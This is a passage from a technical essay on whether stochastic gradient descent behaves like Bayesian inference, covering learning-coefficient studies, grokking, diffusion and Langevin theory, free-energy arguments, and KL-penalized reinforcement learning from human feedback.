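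### Staircases in larger networks

The same pattern appears in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labels. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-layer convolutional network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise could be anywhere. Because there were only 14,520 possible states, they could calculate the exact regret, which is how far the expected reward falls short of the best possible.

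At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it went directly to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese was on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese, wherever the cheese was. At each change, regret quickly dropped and the estimated LLC quickly rose. The estimate for the first stage was fairly consistent, at $28.4\pm5.7$ over 25 random seeds.

Elliott and colleagues also report that Hoogland and colleagues (2025) and Carroll and colleagues (2025) found rising LLCs at transitions in transformers (the architecture behind language models). These transformers were trained on text or on synthetic regression problems.

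Reinforcement learning narrows the gap between $n$ and $t$, because each step uses new episodes. After $S$ steps with batches of size $B$, SGD has used $n=BS$ episodes. Elliott and colleagues prove a version of Watanabe's formula for this setting, with regret in place of loss. The proof assumes that no episode earns more than the optimal expected reward from its starting state, which is true in the grid.

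Even so, the posterior and SGD don't necessarily change at the same time. The number of episodes at which the posterior switches depends on the regrets and coefficients, not on the learning rate. Halving a small learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps SGD needs to leave a plateau. So the two counts can agree at one learning rate and disagree at others. Elliott and colleagues leave the relation between their posterior and SGD as an open problem.

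The loss can also fall in steps without anything Bayesian. For example, a model can learn two separate products, $u_1w_1=1$ and $u_2w_2=0.25$, by gradient descent on the squared error with no noise. If the factors in each pair are equal and both products start at 0.001, each product grows along an S-shaped curve. The first reaches half its target after about 3.5 units of time and the second after about 11. The loss falls, levels off and falls again, and at each drop the model starts using another pair of weights.

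As Chen and colleagues note, researchers have long known that deep linear networks learn the strongest components first. Gradient descent alone therefore produces simple solutions before complex ones. A rise in the LLC shows when a network reorganizes, perhaps more precisely than the loss does, but it is not by itself evidence that SGD trades off loss against volume as a posterior does.

The learning coefficient is also hard to measure at a plateau that SGD later leaves, because the plateau is often a saddle point rather than a local minimum, so the sampler can escape to a lower loss. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at the most degenerate critical points in the autoencoder, though the ordering of the solutions was still correct.

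### When the loss has stopped falling

A preference for low coefficients should be easiest to see among solutions with equal training loss. Grokking provides such a case, in which a network fits its training data early but performs badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained networks with one hidden layer to add numbers modulo 53. They estimated the LLC from the training data alone and averaged the results over 100 seeds. The estimate rose and then fell. As it fell, training accuracy hardly changed while accuracy on new data rose sharply. They interpret this as a move from a complex solution that memorizes to a simpler one that generalizes.

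The measured curves fit that account, but the formulas in the same paper do not establish it. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, the formula for the late, generalizing solution gives a coefficient of 80,896, which is 99 percent of the value for a regular model with as many weights. The bounds for memorization are 2,783 and 27,136. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorization formula holds the first layer fixed and so leaves out most of the weights. If they were, the memorizing solution would be the simpler one. The formula for the generalizing solution also assumes that all the hidden units contribute independently, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks may have lower coefficients than it predicts.

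The posterior cannot explain the delay either. On a fixed dataset it doesn't change with time, so if it favours the generalizing solution at the end of training, it also favoured that solution at the start. Cullen and colleagues accept this. They separate the question of which solution the posterior favours from the question of when SGD reaches it, and their theory addresses only the first.

The networks were also trained with weight decay, which keeps acting when the loss has almost vanished and could have moved them to simpler solutions even without gradient noise. Repeating the runs with full-batch gradients and the same weight decay would separate the two explanations. If the LLC still fell, the noise would not be the cause.

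The mouse experiment has a similar late phase. Once the mouse went straight to the cheese, the LLC estimate declined gradually in every run, although the behaviour stayed the same. The network may have been drifting toward a more degenerate solution. Its outputs may also have been saturating, since a network can only approach a fully deterministic choice by making its outputs ever larger. As the outputs grow, small changes in the weights have less effect, so the estimate falls even though the network has not reached a minimum.

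### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

A direct theory of how SGD behaves near degenerate solutions would explain more than correlations can. In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) propose one, starting from the slow movement of weights late in training that Chen, Qu and Gong measured in 2020. They compare SGD to a particle moving through a porous material such as soil. The pores are weight settings with low loss, and dead ends and narrow passages slow the particle down.

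Let $R(t)$ be the distance the weights have moved after $t$ steps. The theory says that

$$R(t)\propto t^{1/d_w},\qquad d_w=\frac{2\lambda}{d_s}.$$

Brownian motion has $d_w=2$, and larger values of $d_w$ mean slower movement. $\lambda$ is the LLC. The volume of the low-loss region that SGD has visited grows as $t^{d_s/2}$, where $d_s$ is the spectral dimension.

The next step is to replace the diffusion rates in different directions with a single number that depends on a length scale $\xi$:

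$$D=\xi^{\,2-d_w}.$$

In a region where $D$ is constant, the steady state is then proportional to $e^{-L/D}$, in suitable units. The likelihood of $n$ examples is $e^{-nL}$, so the steady state is a posterior with a uniform prior and temperature $nD$. Hennick and De Baerdemacker describe it as a tempered posterior that accounts for which solutions SGD can reach.

They measured movement in three small language models during 1,000 more training steps on children's stories, and in three image classifiers they adapted to a new set of 200 classes.

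| Model | LLC estimate | Spectral dimension | Exponent of $R(t)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | 32 | 21.4 | 0.33 |
| TinyLlama-15M | 76.1 | 48.3 | 0.32 |
| TinyStories-33M | 39.3 | 38.7 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18 | 72.1 | 0.57 | 0.004 |
| ResNet34 | 73.5 | 0.62 | 0.004 |
| VGG16 | 159.7 | 0.14 | 0.001 |

A power law fitted the movement closely in every model, with $r^2$ of at least 0.98. The theory also predicts that $d_s$ should not exceed $\lambda$, and it never did. But Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate $d_s$ by multiplying the measured exponent by $2\lambda$, so the prediction holds whenever the exponent is at most one-half, whatever the LLC is. The result shows that movement was no faster than Brownian motion, but it does not test the link with degeneracy. In the image classifiers there was almost no movement to explain, since an exponent of 0.004 means the distance grows by about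 3 percent between step 1 and step 2,000.

To compare SGD with a posterior, one experiment trained 500 small networks on 512 points from two interlocking crescents. The solutions were sorted into clusters, and the share of SGD runs in each cluster was compared with the share of SGLD samples. The shares differed noticeably, and SGD favoured one cluster too much. After the adjustment for temperature, the KL divergence between the two distributions was only 0.009.

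That number is less impressive than it looks because Hennick and De Baerdemacker set $\xi=0.5$ after checking which values made the predicted SGD distribution fit the observed one. The choice of $\xi$ even determines the direction of the adjustment, since at a fixed $d_s$ a higher LLC raises the temperature if $\xi$ is below 1 and lowers it if $\xi$ is above 1. With $d_w=4$, for example, $D$ is 4 at $\xi=0.5$ and 0.25 at $\xi=2$.

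The comparison used SGLD to approximate the posterior, and this approximation was not independent of the SGD runs. SGLD started from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest LLC, because the posterior should concentrate there. A sampler that starts in the clusters expected to be favoured and runs for a limited time will tend to favour them. The theory also describes only the distribution within a region where the LLC is constant, not how runs divide between regions, which is what the clusters measure.

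The weakest step in the derivation is replacing many diffusion rates with one. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take the noise covariance to be proportional to the Hessian and show that its distance from a multiple of the identity shrinks as the learning rate falls or the batch grows. But that distance shrinks only because the whole covariance does. If the noise is 100 times stronger in one direction than in another, it stays that way at every learning rate, and the shape of the stationary distribution depends on that ratio. In the earlier valley with curvatures 1 and 10, the difference between SGD's distribution and a Gibbs distribution likewise did not shrink at small learning rates.

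The theory also assumes that a steady state exists, which the published abstract acknowledges with the words "if it exists". The abstract also restricts the claim to "vanilla SGD". In the paper's tests on handwritten digits, the LLC correlated strongly with how far the weights moved under SGD but not under Adam. So the slow diffusion is well supported, but the tempered posterior is still a hypothesis.

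### How isotropic noise moves along a set of perfect solutions

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks a narrower question and can answer more of it rigorously. Suppose that the training loss $V$ is zero on a whole set of parameters, and that a run starts somewhere on this set. If the noise is isotropic and the learning rate is very small, where does the run go? The process is

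$$dX=-\beta\nabla V(X)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB,$$

where $B$ is Brownian motion and $\beta$ grows as the learning rate falls.

The two-parameter loss $V=x_1^4x_2^2$ is zero on both coordinate axes. It grows as the square of the distance from the line $x_2=0$, where the LLC is $1/2$, and as the fourth power of the distance from the line $x_1=0$, which is more degenerate and has an LLC of $1/4$.

A run that starts on $x_2=0$, away from the origin, jitters rapidly across the line and moves slowly along it. At a given $x_1$, the fast coordinate $x_2$ settles into a Gaussian with variance $1/(2\beta x_1^4)$. The average of $\beta V$ is therefore $1/2$, wherever the run is on the line. The force along the line is $-\beta\,\partial V/\partial x_1=-4\beta V/x_1$, which averages to $-2/x_1$. Hence

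$$dX_1\approx-\frac{2}{X_1}\,dt+\sqrt2\,dB_1.$$

The pull is toward the origin and grows without limit as the run gets closer. It comes entirely from the jitter, because the loss is zero everywhere on the line. The same pull toward wider parts of a valley appeared in the effective energy for language models. The average of $X_1^2$ falls by 2 per unit of time, so a run that starts at $x_1=1$ takes half a unit on average to reach the origin.

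There it meets the more degenerate line, $x_1=0$, and stays on it, because the low-loss strip around $x_1=0$ is much wider than the strip around $x_2=0$. At a distance of 1 from the origin, the widths are roughly $\beta^{-1/4}$ and $\beta^{-1/2}$, which are 0.1 and 0.01 when $\beta=10{,}000$. Along $x_1=0$, the pull toward the origin is only $-1/(2x_2)$, too weak to hold the run at the origin, so it keeps moving up and down the line.

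Larsson says this calculation is heuristic. The theorem covers any nonnegative analytic loss. It sorts the zero-loss set into pieces by LLC and multiplicity, and studies the Langevin process through its Dirichlet form, which encodes how a random process moves. As $\beta$ grows, the rescaled form converges to a separate form on each piece, at least for suitable test functions. Each limiting form defines a random motion that can leave its piece only by reaching a more degenerate piece or by leaving the region under study.

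Larsson does not prove that the Langevin process itself converges to these motions, or that they join into a single process that moves from piece to piece. If both are true, a run should end in the most degenerate piece it can reach by moving continuously through solutions with zero loss. The run would not reach an even more degenerate solution on a disconnected piece, although the posterior might favour that solution.

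The result applies most directly to SGLD. With isotropic noise, the long-run distribution is already $e^{-\beta V}$ wherever it can be normalized, so a preference for degenerate solutions is unsurprising. Larsson adds a way that a run could find them without climbing any barrier. The proof does not extend directly to noise that depends on direction. It also requires an analytic loss, which excludes ReLU networks.

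### Flat directions without noise

Larsson builds on work by Li, Wang and Arora (2022), who allowed more general noise but required simpler geometry. They assumed that the zero-loss set is a smooth surface and that the loss curves upward in every direction leaving it. They proved that, under these conditions, SGD at a small learning rate converges to a definite motion along the surface, biased toward low curvature.

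On such a surface the LLC is the same everywhere, equal to half the number of directions perpendicular to it, so the drift that Li, Wang and Arora found cannot be a preference for low LLCs. In a posterior, curvature affects only the term that does not grow with $n$. Low curvature and a low LLC also don't always go together in practice. In the grokking experiment, the LLC kept falling after accuracy had levelled off, while the trace of the Hessian rose.

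Realistic noise changes what happens in Larsson's example. Suppose a model predicts $Qz$ from an input $z$, with $Q=x_1^2x_2$, and the labels are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Its average squared error is then proportional to $V$, up to a constant. The gradient on each example is a multiple of $\nabla Q$, which on the line $x_2=0$ is $(0,x_1^2)$. The noise therefore points only across the line and fades near the origin. Averaging over the jitter as before, with half the squared error as the loss, gives a drift along the line of

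$$-\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}\,x_1^3$$

per step. The pull now vanishes at the origin instead of becoming infinite. With $\eta=0.01$, $B=20$ and $\sigma=1$, SGD takes about 300,000 steps to get from $x_1=1$ to $0.5$, and four times as long for the next halving. Isotropic noise with the same variance that minibatch noise has across the line at $x_1=1$ would bring a run all the way to the origin in about 200,000 steps on average.

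Simulated SGD on a closely related loss, $(w_1^2+w_2^2)^2w_1^2$, shows this slowing. The runs zigzag along the line $w_1=0$ toward the origin, where the LLC drops from $1/2$ to $1/3$. After 5,000 steps they had not reached the origin, and their distribution did not match the posterior.

If the last factor is $w_1^4$ instead of $w_1^2$, the runs stop moving along the line $w_1=0$ once they approach it. The gradient $\nabla Q$ is zero on the whole line, so every example has zero gradient there and no noise moves the run. This disagrees mildly with the posterior. The origin and the line both have an LLC of $1/4$ and differ only in multiplicity, so the posterior's preference for the origin grows logarithmically. Raising the bracket to the fourth power lowers the LLC at the origin to $1/6$ and leaves the line at $1/4$. SGD would still be stuck on the line, while the posterior would strongly favour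 the origin.

Separate minima behave the same way. On the loss $(w-w_0)^6(w+w_0)^4$, the minimum at $w_0$ is more degenerate, but simulated runs that started near $-w_0$ never left it. On $(w+w_0)^2(w-w_0)^4$, nearly all runs soon moved from the ordinary minimum to the degenerate one. This agrees with the posterior, though probably for a different reason. With $w_0=1.8$ and $\eta=0.01$, the learning rate times the curvature at the ordinary minimum is about 1.7, and plain gradient descent becomes unstable at 2. The steps overshoot so far that an atypical minibatch can push the run over the barrier. At a much smaller learning rate the runs would stay at the ordinary minimum, but the posterior's preference would not change, because it doesn't depend on the learning rate.

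These models have one or two parameters, and in a large network SGD may usually be able to escape along some noisy direction. The models still show that degeneracy has two opposite effects on SGD. It makes a region large, which helps runs find it, but it also weakens the noise, which makes runs slow to leave that region for a more degenerate one.

### From low coefficients to generalization

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote the function-counting paper with Mingard and colleagues, raised a separate objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He argued that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, even for an ideal Bayesian learner. It shows that the posterior favours parameters with low coefficients, but not that those parameters compute functions that do well on real problems. Whether they do depends on how the architecture maps parameters to functions, which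 the theory takes as given.

The lookup-table example from Lau and colleagues shows that the objection is sound in principle. They reply that real weights behave more like source code, in which case a simple function should leave many weights free to vary. The grokking measurements lend this some support, since the LLC fell as the networks began to generalize, but they come from one arithmetic task. To answer Skalse, a theory would have to predict which functions have low coefficients in a given architecture before anyone trains it.

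## If Bayesian inference is itself an optimization, what has the new description changed?

Bayes' rule is the solution of a minimization problem, so SGD could be Bayesian and still be an optimizer. In the new description, the objective evaluates a distribution over parameters instead of a single setting. This change has consequences only if one fixes the objective before looking at where SGD ends up, because every random process that settles into a stationary distribution lowers some free energy on the way.

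### The posterior as a minimum

The posterior minimizes the free-energy functional at temperature 1 because, as shown earlier, Bayes' rule turns the functional into a KL divergence plus a constant:

$$F(q)=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid D)\big)-\log p(D).$$

*Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) traces the result to Csiszár and to Donsker and Varadhan, who found it independently in 1975. Zellner derived it again in *Optimal Information Processing and Bayes's Theorem* (1988) from the idea that a good learning rule should neither lose nor add information. His criterion is the information in the posterior and the marginal likelihood minus the information in the prior and the likelihood. It falls to zero at the posterior, so he called Bayes' rule 100 percent efficient. In a comment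 printed with the paper, Solomon Kullback pointed out that the criterion is a KL divergence, which made Zellner's calculus unnecessary.

José Bernardo objected that the argument is only as strong as the choice of criterion, and he didn't see what a log-likelihood was supposed to be information about. The complaint is fair because any distribution minimizes some functional, such as the KL divergence from itself. Zellner replied in part that his longer proof extends to other criteria, such as ones that give the prior and the data different weights. With a weight of $1/T$ on the log-likelihood, the solution is the tempered posterior.

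*A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions* (Bissiri, Holmes and Walker, 2013) gives a better reason for the criterion. It replaces the likelihood with any loss function, such as $|\theta-x|$ if $\theta$ is a median. It then requires that learning from two observations one at a time give the same answer as learning from both at once, and proves that only KL meets this requirement within a broad class of divergences.

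For example, suppose two settings have equal prior weight, and each of two observations has a log-likelihood 0.5 nats lower under the second setting than under the first. With the KL penalty, the first setting ends with probability 0.731 whether the observations arrive one at a time or together. With the penalty $\frac12\sum_i(q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$ instead, it ends with 0.742 when they arrive one at a time and 0.750 when they arrive together.

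A loss that is not a log-likelihood has no natural scale, and doubling it has the same effect as halving the temperature. Bissiri and colleagues therefore need separate methods for deciding how much weight to give the loss relative to the prior. In their framework, a Gibbs distribution at any temperature is the posterior for some rescaled loss. So saying that SGD is Bayesian in this broad sense rules out much less than saying that it samples the ordinary posterior.

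Knoblauch and colleagues define a posterior more generally, by three choices: a loss, a divergence from the prior, and a set of distributions to search. Without the divergence, a search over all distributions returns a point mass at the minimum of the loss. Searching over distributions therefore gives the same answer as minimizing the loss directly, until adding the divergence term makes a spread-out distribution better than a single point.

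By the identity above, the distribution with the lowest free energy in any restricted set is also the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{posterior})$. This settles the earlier choice of which direction of the divergence to minimize. The distributions that SGD reaches at different learning rates form such a set, so the learning rate $\eta^*$ of Mandt and colleagues gives the lowest free energy among them. In the valley with curvatures 1 and 10, minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(\text{posterior}\,\|\,q)$ instead gives a free energy about 0.9 nats higher.

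### Deriving SGD from the Bayesian objective

If inference is an optimization, one can ask which approximations turn it into SGD. Khan and Rue (2021), in *The Bayesian Learning Rule*, start from $F(q)$ and restrict $q$ to Gaussians with an adjustable mean $m$ and a fixed covariance, the identity matrix. The entropy of such a Gaussian does not depend on $m$, so it drops out. Descending $F$ then means

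$$m_{t+1}=m_t-\rho\,\nabla_m\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\bar\ell(\theta)\big],$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the total loss including the prior's penalty and $\rho$ is the learning rate. Replacing the average over $q$ by the value at its mean gives gradient descent, and estimating the gradient on a minibatch gives SGD.

Replacing the average loss over the Gaussian with the loss at its mean $m$ leaves the gradient unchanged for a quadratic loss, but can change it greatly near a degenerate minimum. For the loss $w^4$ and unit variance, the gradient of the average is $4m^3+12m$, while SGD uses $4m^3$. At $m=0.1$ these are 1.204 and 0.004. A narrower Gaussian would shrink the gap, but when the width is fixed, the method doesn't determine what it should be.

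A richer set of distributions leads to a more complex algorithm. If the covariance can vary too, the same procedure gives a form of Newton's method, which divides the gradient by the curvature. RMSprop and Adam follow from diagonal covariances and several further approximations. One of these, the square root in their denominators, does not come from the Bayesian objective, and Khan and Rue remove it in one of their new algorithms.

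Mandt and colleagues make a different claim. They treat SGD's position as a draw from $q$, with minibatch noise determining how wide $q$ is. Khan and Rue treat the position as the mean of $q$ and assume the width. Minibatch noise is only an inconvenience in their derivation, which works equally well for gradient descent with no noise. Khan and Rue add that they do not claim the algorithms work well because of this derivation.

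Optimization and inference thus differ in whether one optimizes over points or over distributions, with a penalty on concentrated distributions. SGD is hard to classify as one or the other because one can derive it from either.

### A process that aims at nothing

The triviality objection is that lowering a free energy takes no special ability. For example, a process might have two states, A and B, such as dry and wet days, and start in B. From A it stays in A with probability 0.9, and from B it moves to A with probability 0.3. In the long run it spends three quarters of its time in A, because at that proportion moves from A to B ($0.75\times0.1$) are as frequent as moves from B to A ($0.25\times0.3$).

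| Step | Probability of A | KL to stationary distribution (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.08 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

If each state's energy is minus the log of its long-run probability (0.29 for A and 1.39 for B), the KL column equals the expected energy minus the entropy, which is a free energy. The weather steadily lowers this free energy, but that doesn't mean it is trying to be dry three days in four.

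Merhav (2010), in *Data Processing Theorems and the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, gives a short proof that a Markov process (one whose next state depends only on its present state) never gets farther from its stationary distribution, as measured by KL divergence. Suppose two copies of the process start from different distributions. Both use the same transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio of their joint probabilities for the present and next states. The divergence between the joint distributions therefore equals the divergence between the present-state distributions. Ignoring the present state cannot make the copies easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the next-state distributions is no larger. If the second copy starts in the stationary distribution, it stays there, so the first copy's divergence from that distribution never increases.

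The proof needs a stationary distribution but not detailed balance. (The divergence need not fall, however. A process that moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 with certainty keeps the same divergence forever.)

KL is also only one of infinitely many quantities that a Markov process lowers. Merhav describes a family of divergences that all fall, one for each convex function, including the chi-squared divergence in the table. Bissiri and colleagues had a reason to single out KL, because they required updating to be coherent. Saying that a Markov process minimizes a free energy also singles out KL, but nothing in the dynamics gives a reason for that choice.

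SGD with a fixed dataset, a constant learning rate and independently drawn minibatches is a Markov process, so the theorem applies to its actual steps, without requiring Gaussian noise or a continuous-time approximation. Chaudhari and Soatto's free-energy result is a version of the same fact, because they define the implicit potential from the stationary distribution. Even a faulty program that increased the loss inside a bounded region would lower a free energy if it had a stationary distribution.

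### What gives the claim content

The reply is to fix the energy and the temperature without using the observed distribution. *A Second Law for Open Markov Processes* (2014) shows that for a process in detailed balance, the KL divergence from equilibrium is the excess free energy divided by the temperature. This identity is informative in physics because physicists can measure a system's energy levels and the temperature of its surroundings separately from the distribution. A prediction of how much more common low-energy states are could then turn out to be wrong.

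For SGD, the obvious energy is the training loss, and the temperature should follow from the learning rate, the batch size and the measured noise. Suppose networks A and B have losses of 0.2 and 0.5, and the calculated temperature is 0.1. SGD should then visit A about 20 times as often as B. If it visits A only three times as often, the claim is false, even though the divergence from the stationary distribution falls at every step.

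Fixing only one of the two quantities makes the claim much weaker. If the losses are fixed but the temperature is free, a temperature of 0.27 fits the observed ratio of three perfectly. With 100 networks, however, there are 99 independent ratios and only one temperature to adjust, so the ratios could contradict the claim. If the energies are free, they can be chosen to match every ratio, however many networks there are.

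Both thermodynamic studies of small image classifiers leave one quantity free, the temperature in the first and the energy in the second. Mandt and colleagues aim to match a posterior that is set by the model, the prior and the data, which fixes both quantities. Their claim can therefore fail, and it failed badly for plain SGD on the protein data. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also make a substantive claim when they describe SGD's steady state as a tempered posterior, though choosing the length scale after seeing the results weakens it.

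A similar dispute surrounds the free energy principle in theoretical neuroscience. According to this principle, anything that persists as a distinct thing must behave as if it were minimizing a free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), an exposition by its proponents, calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action, from which nobody learns how to throw a ball. The proponents argue that committing to a specific model produces a falsifiable theory. That defence works for SGD too, but then the evidence supports the specific model rather than the general principle.

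Even when energy and temperature are fixed, the only substantive claim is which distribution is stationary, since the steady decrease in free energy follows from that. One exception is isotropic noise, for which the theorem of Jordan and colleagues adds that the descent is steepest in the Wasserstein distance. Merhav's theorem also gives no rate, so it cannot establish that a run of practical length gets anywhere near the stationary distribution.

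### The same model in different coordinates

A second difficulty is that the entropy term depends on the choice of coordinates when the parameters are continuous, because it measures spread relative to a density that is uniform in those coordinates. This problem does not arise for a finite set of states, where entropy is the same however the states are labeled.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$ between 0 and 1, and its loss has two equally deep minima with equal curvature, at $w=0.04$ and $w=0.64$. At a low temperature, the distribution proportional to $e^{-L/T}$ puts half the probability near each minimum. If we write $w=u^2$ and treat $u$ as the parameter, the model can compute the same functions with the same losses. But the curvature at each minimum is $4w$ times larger in $u$ than in $w$, so the first valley becomes 2.5 times wider and the second 1.6 times narrower. The same formula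 applied to $u$ therefore puts 80 percent of the probability near the first minimum. Lowering the temperature further does not change this split, because it narrows both valleys by the same factor.

The functional that uses a KL divergence from a prior avoids this problem. A uniform prior on $w$ becomes the density $2u$ on $u$, which is four times larger at the second minimum and restores the even split. Minimizing loss minus temperature times entropy amounts to assuming a uniform prior in the chosen coordinates, so the choice of coordinates is a hidden assumption about which functions are plausible.

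SGD takes its steps in particular parameters, and using those as the coordinates makes the target definite but not Bayesian. A small gradient step in $u$ moves $w$ about $4w$ times as far as a step in $w$ at the same learning rate, which is 0.16 times as far at the first minimum and 2.56 times as far at the second. Rewriting the model in other parameters therefore generally changes how often SGD finds each function, but not the posterior under a stated prior. If SGD matches that posterior in one parameterization, it will usually not match it in another.

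The old description, of SGD as minimizing a loss, depends less on the parameterization. The parameterization affects which minimum SGD reaches, but not which functions have the lowest loss.

### A target that someone chose

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers do choose a target distribution, although not over parameters. The method fine-tunes a language model to write text $x$ that earns a high reward $r(x)$, where the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing expected reward alone favours a model that always writes the single best text. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for departing from the original model $\pi_0$:

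$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

This is minus the free-energy functional, with $-r$ as the energy, $\beta$ as the temperature and $\pi_0$ as the prior. By the same argument as for the posterior, the best model is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of an agent's states and notes that this argument is mathematically the standard justification for variational inference.

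Suppose the original model gives three replies with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At $\beta=1$ the target probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. At $\beta=0.25$ the reply with the highest reward has probability 0.95, and without the penalty it has probability 1.

The triviality objection does not apply here, because developers fix the reward, $\beta$ and $\pi_0$ before training begins. Korbak and colleagues stress that this separates two kinds of failure. The target may poorly represent what people want, or training may not reach it. With SGD and the implicit potential, the second kind is impossible because the target is derived from the result of training.

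The Bayesian description is also useful in practice because it suggests other ways to reach the same target, such as generating texts from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the divergence matters more than the reward maximization. They cite methods that minimize a different divergence from a target distribution and work about as well, although these methods are not equivalent to reinforcement learning.

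A chosen target is still not necessarily where training ends. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the equivalence concerns training that has converged, and that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early at the same KL divergence. In one comparison it cites, the penalty gained more of the reward that training used but no more of the true reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a related gap. During training, expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and their account does not explain why. (Near $\pi_0$, the exact targets for decreasing values of $\beta$ do have this relation, but nothing shows that training passes through those targets in turn.)

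This result also doesn't depend on whether SGD is Bayesian. A language model defines a distribution over texts, so a single setting of its parameters has a definite free energy. Developers use SGD or Adam to look for settings with low free energy, which is ordinary optimization over individual parameter settings. This would work the same way if the optimizer's noise were unrelated to any posterior.

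### One run or many

A single trained network has one setting of the parameters, not a distribution over them. In the two-state example, the KL divergence falls from 1.39 to 0.45 to 0.17 only for the distribution across possible runs. An individual run is always either in A, with an energy of 0.29, or in B, with an energy of 1.39. It switches between them forever, so its energy keeps rising and falling. If it starts in A, its first move raises its energy.

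A single run eventually reveals the stationary distribution through the share of time it spends in each state. In the example, successive positions are correlated, so four steps give about as much information as one independent draw. After 100 steps, the share of time in A is typically off from 0.75 by about 0.09. A network may need far more steps than any practical run contains, because crossing a barrier between minima can take so long.

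Attributing a goal to the ensemble is also strange, because the runs don't affect one another. Each run follows only its own gradients and random errors. In the free-energy picture with isotropic noise, the entropy term moves probability away from regions where runs are dense, but this spreading appears only in the ensemble as a whole.

One also has to specify what varies between the runs. If they all start from the same weights and differ only in their minibatches, they can reach only finitely many points after any given number of steps. Their distribution is then concentrated on isolated points, so its KL divergence from a smooth posterior is infinite at every step. Getting a finite, falling divergence usually requires random starting weights, which are unrelated to gradient noise.

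If the ensemble matches the posterior, someone who trains one network knows the odds of ending up with each kind of network, but doesn't get the benefits of averaging over the posterior. Suppose two settings have equal posterior probability and assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct label. A single draw has an average log loss of 0.40 nats, while the averaged prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36. Getting the lower loss requires several networks, even if SGD samples the posterior perfectly.

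## Is the objective of training still the loss?

Training code still differentiates the loss, and changing the loss changes the result. But the loss doesn't determine which of many equally good networks a run produces. Neither the free energies that researchers have proposed nor a count of the possible networks reliably determines this. People disagree partly because they use "objective" to mean at least three different things.

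### What "objective" can mean

An engineer who trains an image classifier wants few errors on new images. Nobody can count those errors in advance, and an error count has no useful gradient, so the code typically differentiates the average cross-entropy on a minibatch plus weight decay instead. A researcher who wants to predict the weights after a million steps may need a different function from either of these, such as the implicit potential.

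These three functions can have different minima. In Ziyin and colleagues' two-parameter model, for example, the loss is lowest when the product of the parameters is near the correct value, but with noisy labels a high enough learning rate drives both parameters to zero. A function whose minimum predicted this outcome would have to be lowest where both parameters are zero and the network has learned nothing.

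### Three answers

The traditional view treats the loss as the objective and gradient noise as a defect. Textbooks present SGD this way, and engineers act on this view when they lower the learning rate near the end of a run to reduce the noise. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) defend a more elaborate version, in which the optimizer lowers the loss and the architecture makes simple functions common among the low-loss parameter settings. The main difficulty is that a large network has a vast number of settings with the same loss, so predicting the result requires a further assumption about which of them the optimizer reaches.

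Chaudhari and Soatto hold one form of the free-energy view, and *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* presents another. In both, the objective is a function of a distribution over parameters. This objective can favor wide regions over narrow ones with the same loss, because wide regions hold more probability. However, it changes with the learning rate, the batch size and the parameterization. A run that lowers its learning rate over its last 1,000 steps would have a new objective at each of those steps. Nobody chose these objectives, either. Engineers usually pick a learning rate because it gave good results, without considering the temperature it implies.

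On a deflationary view, the question does not arise, because a stationary distribution is a prediction, not an aim. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) takes a similar view of the goals of trained AI systems, treating talk of goals as a way of classifying patterns of behaviour, but does not extend this to the training process itself. The best objection is that an engineer can use the loss to control training. Moving the minimum of the loss generally changes where runs end up, in a predictable direction, at any reasonable learning rate. A deflationist can reply that this is only another prediction, about what would happen under a different loss. The reply is fair, but it concedes much of what people meant by calling the loss an objective.

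### Two runs, one at ten times the learning rate

Suppose that two runs use the same data, batch size and loss, and that the loss has a single minimum, at 0.20. The second run has ten times the learning rate of the first. The runs settle at average losses of 0.21 and 0.30. (In a quadratic valley with constant noise, the excess over the minimum is proportional to the learning rate, as it is here.)

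On the traditional view, the second run has done worse, and the engineer should lower its learning rate. This is good advice, because the loss would then fall to 0.21. But the traditional view doesn't explain why the loss settled at 0.30 in particular.

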